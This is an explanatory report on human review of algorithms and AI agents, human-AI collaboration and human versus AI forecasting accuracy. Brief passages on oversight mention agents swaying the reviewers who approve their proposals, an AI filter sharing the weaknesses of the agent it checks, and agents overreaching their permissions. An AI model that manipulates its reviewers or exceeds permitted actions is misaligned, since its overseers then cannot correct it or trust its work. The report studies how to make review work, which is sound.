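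A later meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, partly reconciles the two. According to National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), Jackson Lu and colleagues concluded that people's attitudes depend on how capable they think the AI is and whether they think the task needs personal treatment. People readily use AI to forecast share prices but hesitate to let it diagnose their skin cancer. A manager who believes her customers are unlike anyone else's will presumably override an agent's decisions more often.

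The right to override an algorithm can reduce people's aversion to using it. According to *Beyond Black Boxes*, Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2018 that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly. The same happened in the pricing experiment where human control lowered prices. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) report delegation rates of 45% to 86% for that experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*

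An American car-parts retailer used a tool to pick out slow-selling products to remove from its shelves, but its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested whether the buyers made better decisions than the tool. For 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the firm followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random (George Mason University, 2021). *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. However, they raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

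Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two larger trials at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can lower the price further. Their overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The managers know about trends that haven't reached the sales data yet, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adjusts to each market. A second group of managers approves the overrides in batches that can include thousands of products, and checks only that the overall discount suits the country.

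The first trial covered the half of the overrides that Zalando's software predicted would do worst, and blocked some of them at random for 15 days. Prices rose by 30%, sales fell by 65% and profit rose by 237%, though the profit percentage is hard to interpret because some of these products would otherwise have lost money. The second trial covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides whatever their predicted quality. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly overall, but blocking the better-rated half of the overrides reduced profit.

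Both trials lasted about two weeks, too short to measure the cost of unsold coats in a warehouse, so their results may understate the value of the managers' discounts. But they show that a firm can predict fairly well which overrides will be bad before they take effect.

Other research fits the theory that an override helps when the person knows something the agent doesn't. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* reports a trial at an aluminium seller in which salespeople earned more profit when they saw the price recommended by a model of their own past behaviour. The thesis behind that trial, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, found that the model did better in most cases, but people did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts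 when past data were thin or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when under pressure from others in the business.

A bad override can also do harm beyond one day's lost profit. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary of research by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, notes that overrides change the sales data the algorithm learns from, and so affect its later recommendations.

### Do people and AI do better together?

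The widest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare studies with different scoring systems, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary.

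People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, where it was 0.27. Tasks that involved creating text, images or other content showed a gain of 0.19. That gain could have been chance, since it was based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

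It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. One experiment used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

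Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice only if they are good at the task themselves.

This is weaker evidence against human review than it looks, because the comparison sets a high standard. A firm can't choose the better of the two until it knows which one is better. Accuracy scores also usually count every error equally, but a reviewer who makes the shop slightly less accurate may still save it money by catching the expensive errors. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the results provide little evidence about other ways to divide the work.

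The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October with generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed that comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from dividing tasks, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new finding as a hypothesis to test, because the studies differed in many other ways.

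*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a more hopeful reading of the 2024 results. In most of the experiments, participants never found out whether their decisions had turned out well, so they had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. The pattern is tentative, but giving a manager last week's results takes little effort.

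In *Beyond Black Boxes*, 976 managers worked on a strategic problem with GPT-4o, with a specialised set of AI agents, or with no AI. GPT-4o modestly improved the quality of their work, as judged by experts. The specialised agents didn't improve it on average, but they helped experienced managers. Highly educated managers became more confident without doing better, so a firm choosing a reviewer should probably care more about experience than degrees.

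### Does reviewing wear out the reviewer?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Machines take over routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, but people need the routine work to keep the skills those cases require. For example, a manager may have approved the agent's prices for a year without setting any herself. If a rival then goes bankrupt and sells its stock at half price, she has to take over while out of practice, in a situation that is new to the agent.

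In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence is narrower than that claim. They cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. They also cite research showing that people mistake fluent writing for accuracy, and that experienced developers assume an agent will do what its plan says. But the essay writers weren't overseeing anything, and the developers' shortcuts show how people review today without showing that they used to review better.

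The closest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that experienced doctors detected fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI. Those doctors used AI as an assistant. Nobody seems to have measured the same managers' judgement before and after a year of approving an agent's prices.

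Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan while it acts. They seem right about the difficulty, but this doesn't establish that reviewers' skill declines, or how fast. If Bainbridge's irony applies here, and relying on automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it, a firm that tests its reviewers in their first month will overestimate how well they review in their third year. Agents can also sway the people who approve their proposals, so a falling rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean the proposals are improving.

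### What improves review

The best evidence is for *independent decisions*, in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person settles any disagreement. Berger and colleagues compared this with showing a person the AI's advice, using more than 41,000 existing judgements from 10 datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending. Independent decisions were more accurate in all 10 datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

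The gain comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. When the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, people who saw its advice changed their minds only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

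An owner who mainly fears expensive mistakes by her agent should therefore hesitate to use this method. Independent decisions gained about 10 points when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and lost about 12 points when it was wrong. On those averages, the advantage disappears if missing an AI's error costs about three times as much as rejecting its good advice. In the pricing example, it costs 20 times as much. The method also takes a lot of work, because one person has to decide every case unaided and a second has to settle 22% to 49% of them, so it suits choosing between two suppliers better than setting 4,000 prices a day.

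*Fewer but weightier approvals* make more sense for those. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that when a reviewer tires, safety is highest if the system refers only some actions to her, and referring more can make things worse. For example, suppose 200 of the 4,000 prices are wrong. A manager who looks at all of them for seven seconds each might catch 10% of the errors, or 20. If software instead picks out the 400 riskiest prices, and these include 120 of the errors, she has 72 seconds for each. If she now catches 60% of the errors she sees, she stops 72. She also has far fewer good prices to spoil. (The catch rates here are guesses, and the benefit depends on how well the software picks.)

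The programming figures support the same conclusion. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people read the plans, though they may reject one simply because they want something else. People also have less to review when an agent asks for help at the right times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems that were almost equally accurate alone. To reach a reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

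Replacing approvals with rules written in advance can be risky. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a trial in which, among the first 94 participants, people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved the agent's actions one at a time. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, and none had the help of a risk department, as a trading firm would. Even so, an owner who sets her own limits for an agent should test them.

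AI help for reviewers has had mixed results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), written analysis from a language model did not significantly change how accurately people predicted incomes or reoffending. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were hardly more accurate.

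AI seems more useful for filtering decisions than for explaining them. The automated check in Anthropic's test stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and Zalando's software could identify the managers' worst overrides. But a filter built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's weaknesses, as happened when one copy of Claude managed another in Anthropic's office shop. Companies that build AI already depend heavily on AI filters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff at these companies review less than 0.01% of what their internal agents do.

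*Rotation* has only indirect support. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the work unaided. The drop from 17% to 5% within a session suggests that breaks would help, but nobody tried them in that test. Rotation also has a drawback in a strategic setting, because a manager who has watched one rival for months may recognise a bluff that her replacement would miss.

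*Seeded errors* are mainly a way to find out whether review is working. The firm plants wrong proposals among the real ones and, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises, blocks any that the reviewer approves from taking effect. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate for real errors is probably between about 46% and 74%, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests a cruder test that needs no planted errors, which is to conclude that a reviewer isn't reviewing if she never overrides an agent known to make errors.

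Planted errors don't measure how often the manager replaces a good price with a worse one. To measure that, the retailer could leave a random few of her overrides unapplied, as the car-parts firm did, and compare the profits. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which firms may turn to other uses, so the manager should at least know about it. Both tests also need many cases, so the owner will never learn from them whether a reviewer helps with a decision the shop makes only twice a year.

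## How accurate human and AI forecasts are

A shop owner facing a decision that comes up twice a year can at least find out whether people or AI systems tend to forecast better. Researchers test this by asking both to forecast hundreds of unrelated events, then comparing the forecasts with what happens. In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than every AI system. By 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as they were, although the people who run and enter forecasting contests still disagree about how much that means.

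### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A lower score is better. In an invented example, the retailer's manager and her pricing agent each forecast whether a rival will match a price cut and whether a supplier will deliver late. The rival matches the cut, and the supplier delivers on time.

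| | Chance that the rival matches | Chance that the supplier is late | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 70% | 20% | 0.09 and 0.04 | 0.065 |
| Agent | 90% | 40% | 0.01 and 0.16 | 0.085 |

The manager has the better score, even though the agent was closer about the rival. Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Luck plays a large part in these scores. If an event really has a chance *q* of happening and a forecaster says *f*, her average score will be

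*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

The second term is her own error, which disappears if she gives the right probability, so exaggerating makes her expected score worse. The first term is unavoidable luck. On an event with a 30% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. On an event with a 2% chance, a mediocre forecaster who says 10% scores about 0.026 on average. Her score is about eight times better, but only because her question was easier. Comparing two forecasters' scores therefore means little unless they answered the same questions.

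### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a test made up entirely of questions about the future, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than every model's. The leading models did only about as well as the public's median forecast.

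Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from published statistics. One was whether there would be more riots than usual in the Philippines over a certain 30 days. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One of these was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Dataset questions suit AI because a forecaster can do well on them by looking up a long record and working out how often something happens. Market questions more often concern one-off events, though a table of statistics could settle some of them too.

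By October 2025 the gap had narrowed. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future*, reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A perfect forecaster's score would worsen by the same 0.020 if every probability were off by 14 percentage points. GPT-4.5 probably forecast less well than its score suggests, because on market questions it mostly repeated the market prices it had been shown. Bastani and colleagues extended the linear trend and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

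Parity seems to have come a little sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models that search for news and split each question into smaller ones. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though *The copier line*, an analysis from August, found that no entrant had demonstrably beaten the market prices themselves.

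A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is none, and this one is weakened by the fact that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answered questions from 2026. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions and uses models that entered in between. Suppose that the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.04 in 2026. The new system would then appear to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters. But if the older model had become 0.02 worse by then, perhaps because its knowledge was out of date, the superforecasters would actually be 0.01 ahead. (These numbers are invented, and the real comparison has more steps.) The institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time.

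Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives more weight to this problem, but the company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in how humans compare with AI. It objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark averaged about eight forecasters per question, while even a basic client job typically uses at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives.

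The age of the baseline mainly makes the comparison less certain, and could favour either side. The objection about teams is more serious, because it suggests that the benchmark understates what a client would get from superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October results complained that the benchmark was instead unfair to AI, because it compared one model with the median of a crowd. That was a reasonable complaint about GPT-4.5, but it doesn't apply to systems like Cassi's that combine several models.

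When so many systems enter, luck can also be mistaken for skill. One respondent to a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on early dataset results, but three had dropped back by mid-April. July's early results are harder to explain by chance, because 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

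The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would make most of these adjustments unnecessary. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions into one, usually by taking the median, and combines the professionals' forecasts the same way. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March.

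Metaculus scores the bot team against the professionals by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 75% to an event that happened and the bots gave 60%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for each season.

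| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

(The last interval is an estimate worked out from the p-value of 0.935.)

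In the second quarter of 2025, a year after the contests began, Metaculus found that professionals still led the bots by far more than chance could explain. The bots scored −20, which means they typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. By the following spring, the professionals' lead had almost disappeared. The bots scored −0.26, which means they gave about a quarter of one percent less. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was a fair description of the 2025 results but not of those from 2026.

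The change from spring to summer is too small to be meaningful. The spring result was also less one-sided than it sounds. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on questions with numerical answers. That might interest a firm forecasting next month's sales, but only 21 questions had numerical answers.

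The best individual people still seem slightly better than the best individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Combining bots narrows the gap. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while ten bots combined scored −1.25. But adding weak bots lowers the combined score, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08. A firm that wants to match a team of professionals would therefore do better to combine only a few good systems.

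Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, an open contest held each season with around 50 questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. At the time of the post, Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). These standings were provisional because the contest was still running, and de Neufville works with Preseen.

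The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest between teams. It has so few questions that luck matters a lot, and only two of the ten best people from spring were in the top ten partway through summer. A high place can also reflect persistence, because many entrants answer only a few questions. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a Metaculus bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also only 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

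### Picking winners on Kickstarter

Few of these questions resemble the choices a manager makes at work. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) came closer by asking people and models to predict which new products would attract the most money. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising funds on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products in advance. All had launched after the models' training data ended.

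Each model saw two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It judged every pair in both orders, and these 870 comparisons produced a full ranking. A group of 346 managers with experience evaluating business options did the same task with the same information. Three investors with MBAs also ranked the projects, under supervision and without technology.

Csaszar and colleagues then compared the rankings with the money raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecaster got the order exactly right, and 0 means the ranking was no better than chance. The human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. Adding people to the best model didn't improve its accuracy.

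AI beat people by much more here than in any of the forecasting contests, probably because the people were different. The managers came from an online survey service, and three investors are too few to represent their profession. Neither group could phone a founder or try a prototype, as someone investing a lot of money might. Thirty projects is also a small sample. By a rough calculation, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 to 0.9, and the top score among many models is usually partly luck. Still, most firms don't employ superforecasters, so a firm choosing between its own managers and a good model for a first look at proposals should take this result seriously.

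We can learn less about strategic decisions from the Kickstarter rankings. Kickstarter's backers don't change their minds because somebody has ranked the projects, but the kettle retailer's rival may respond to what he thinks the retailer expects him to do. Most of the Metaculus and ForecastBench questions have the same limitation.

### What a good forecast is worth

Some forecasting firms cite their profits instead of contest scores. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, which would mean nearly a fivefold gain every month. Another firm, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but these are the firms' own claims, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences.

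Even if the figures are right, they don't show that AI forecasts more accurately than people. A program can profit by being the first to trade on an out-of-date price, and it can place hundreds of bets too small to be worth a person's time. The founder with the $2 million said he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money. But Alexander suspects that bots are very slightly better than the best people at forecasting financial questions, partly because Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus tournament on them. He thinks people are very slightly better at everything else.

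For most businesses, the price of a forecast probably matters more than a difference this small. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks. Preseen gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though nobody will know for years who was right.

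A more accurate forecast is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. The kettle retailer should cut her price if the chance that her rival matches it is below about 34%. Suppose the true chance is 20%. If a forecaster says 30%, she still makes the right choice. If the forecaster says 40%, she leaves the price alone and makes an average of £50 a week less than if she had cut it. The Brier score would count the second error as four times as bad as the first, but it does not measure how much money she loses.

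### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think trained people have already removed most of the avoidable error from their Brier scores, and that most of the remaining error is due to luck. Chess, by contrast, involves no luck, so a machine that calculates better can keep increasing its lead over people.

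Alexander usually disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, but he admits that he has thought about this prediction for a long time without finding a decisive refutation. He treats it as a test. If AI matches the best human forecasters but doesn't pass them, Kapoor and Narayanan may also be right about other skills, such as persuasion. If it keeps improving, he thinks we should expect it to pass people at those skills too. On the current trend, bots would be well ahead by the middle of 2027, and he expects a decisive answer within two years.

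How much of a forecaster's error counts as luck depends on what the forecaster knows, which complicates the idea of a ceiling. De Neufville describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, from the election board's published documents. Suppose an outcome looks 50% likely to someone who can't read them and 95% likely to someone who can. The best possible average score is 0.25 for the first person and about 0.05 for the second. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it may be able to remove error that people have to treat as luck. But research can't reveal a decision that a president hasn't made yet, and nobody knows how much of the error in geopolitical forecasts is of that kind.

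The results so far count against anyone who expected the best human forecasters to stay ahead for long. Bastani and colleagues recall that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed AI would need another 10 to 15 years to match them. But both sides of this argument would have predicted that AI would match them in 2026, so the results can't settle which side is right. The contests also mix questions about politics with questions about car deliveries and share sales, and they combine people's forecasts by formula, which differs from having a team of trained people debate an election with software to help them.

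More seasons of the same size may not settle it either. With the 99 questions that Metaculus used in spring 2026, a team had to lead by nearly four points for anyone to be confident that it was really better. That margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions. Contests like these will quickly show if AI becomes much better than the best human forecasters, but a slight lead could remain uncertain for years.

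## What a human forecast adds to a machine's

Even if a contest proved that AI is slightly better at forecasting than people, the retailer would still have a reason to ask her manager for a forecast, because she can combine the two. A less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one if they tend to be wrong in different ways.

### The best weight for a worse forecaster

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper on airline passenger numbers, Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two forecasts. They noted that people with two forecasts usually keep the better one and discard the other, although the discarded one nearly always contains some independent information.

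Suppose the retailer's agent and her manager both forecast next month's heater sales, and neither is habitually too high or too low. Let *m* be the typical size of the machine's errors, *p* the typical size of the person's, and *ρ* the correlation between them. The weight on the person that gives the smallest expected squared error is

*w* = (*m*² − *ρmp*) / (*m*² + *p*² − 2*ρmp*)

and the machine gets the rest. The table uses invented error sizes of 1 for the agent and 1.25 for the manager. The agent alone has an error variance (average squared error) of 1.

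| Correlation | Best weight on the manager | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, the manager's forecast should get about a third of the weight, and including it reduces the error variance by 16%. At 0.8 it adds nothing. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that both forecasts should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below the smaller error size divided by the larger. Above that, the manager's forecast gets a negative weight, so the owner should adjust the agent's figure away from hers. The manager is then making the agent's mistakes in exaggerated form, so if her forecast is higher than the agent's, both are probably too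 high.

Real business forecasts may well be near the bottom of this table. According to *Combining Forecasts* (2020), forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly.

The owner also has to estimate the weights, and two years of monthly forecasts give her only 24 pairs of errors to work from. Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average does at least as well as estimated weights. Claeskens and colleagues explain that errors in the weights add to the errors in the forecasts. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual tests also often fail to detect better weights. In one of its simulations, the right weight was 0.25, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the test failed more than half the time to show that estimated weights beat an even split.

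With these error sizes, however, an even split beats the agent alone only if the correlation is below about 0.58, so it isn't a safe default.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose the agent gives every supplier a 30% chance of delivering late. The manager says 50% for half of them and 10% for the others, and the true rates are 36% and 24%. She is right that the first group is late more often, but she greatly exaggerates the difference, so her average Brier score is 0.226, worse than the agent's 0.210. If the owner moves each of the agent's forecasts 30% of the way towards the manager's, they become 36% and 24%, which match the true rates and score 0.206.

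### Can anyone improve on a market price?

A prediction market's price already combines many people's forecasts, so it is a demanding test of whether another forecaster adds anything. ForecastBench, the benchmark on which AI reached parity with superforecasters, shows entrants a price for each of its market questions. *The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, tested 527 entrants against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, since some entrants would look impressive by luck.

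That test is harder than the post suggests. The post describes the benchmark as the price forecasters were given, but the calculation uses the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the earlier one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, told the author that the later price is the right reference because the competing systems have tools.

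The superforecasters came close to passing. On 57 questions, their median forecast scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. That difference would count as significant if it were the only one tested. The author thinks it is fair to consider the gap alone because others had singled out the superforecasters beforehand. That seems reasonable, but 57 questions are too few to settle whether skilled people can improve on a market.

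A forecaster who is less accurate than the market price may still add useful information to it, like the manager with her exaggerated view of the suppliers. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this with four open language models, without web search, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the models with those forecasts improved the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%.

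The models helped most where few people had already made a forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, but only 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance both on the prediction market Polymarket and on a separate set of 1,173 later questions. The models could add only about half as much value when they saw the existing forecast before giving their own.

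Tiwari and colleagues added machine forecasts to existing ones, most of them from people, whereas the retailer wants to add a person's forecast to a machine's. If adding human forecasts works similarly, her manager should write down a forecast before seeing the agent's. The manager should also expect to improve forecasts of a local supplier's reliability more than forecasts of interest rates, which thousands of people already make.

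### People who forecast with a model

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of people and models working together. It covers 77 people in teams of three, some of whom could use a language model. Each team discussed ten Polymarket questions, and each person then gave their own forecast. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

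| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly copied the model | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who used the model to check a guess scored worse than 25, which is what anyone would have scored by saying 50% every time. The nine who reasoned with the model did better than each of the four models. Their average was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market.

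These results are a poor basis for telling a manager how to work. Ming sorted people into styles afterwards, according to how they had worked, instead of assigning the styles in advance. The best group also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so those people might have forecast well however they used the model. Because people worked in threes, each group of nine may represent only a few separate discussions. The copiers' scores are also puzzling, since the weakest model scored 7.1 alone and people who copied it faithfully should have done about as well. Ming is preparing a larger study that will assign styles where feasible.

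Averaging a person's forecast with a strong model's can make it worse. In the Kickstarter contest, Csaszar and colleagues combined the best person's ranking with the best model's, and the correlation with the money raised fell from 0.74 to 0.67 because the person was much less accurate than the model but had equal weight. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a firm adds a person as the final filter and gets more noise.

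The opposite mistake is to give the machine too much influence. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which 97 researchers and a set of trading programs bet on whether published findings would hold up when somebody repeated the study. In sociology, the mixed market had an average error of 0.42, better than people alone (0.54) or programs alone (0.47). In psychology, people alone had an error of 0.38, and adding the programs raised it to 0.52, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

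Each field had only five findings, so either result could be luck. But traders with more money have more influence on the price in a market, and each program had $500 while each person had $25 per finding. The researchers adjusted other settings to balance the two sides, but the programs evidently still outweighed the psychologists' better forecasts.

### Forecasting what a shop will sell

Firms forecast demand constantly, so evidence from retailers is more practical than evidence from forecasting contests about world events. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. When merchants could change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm, profitability rose by 4.92% on average. By contrast, the car-parts buyers who rejected a tool's choice of products to drop had lowered their firm's profitability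 by 5.77%.

The difference may be because the merchants changed the information the algorithm used and then let it decide, while the buyers replaced its decision. The two decisions also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove this explanation. But *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* is consistent with it. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, an algorithm that learned how much weight to give human judgement was more accurate than planners who adjusted its forecasts by hand.

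Planners sometimes adjust a forecast without having any new information. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer, along with two laboratory experiments. Managers reacted strongly to AI errors, making larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly. An agent can use data on its own past errors, so an adjustment that only reflects last month's miss adds little. The master's thesis *Human Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (2020) reports that a combined human-machine system performed worse when people could override every step, because they overrode it so heavily.

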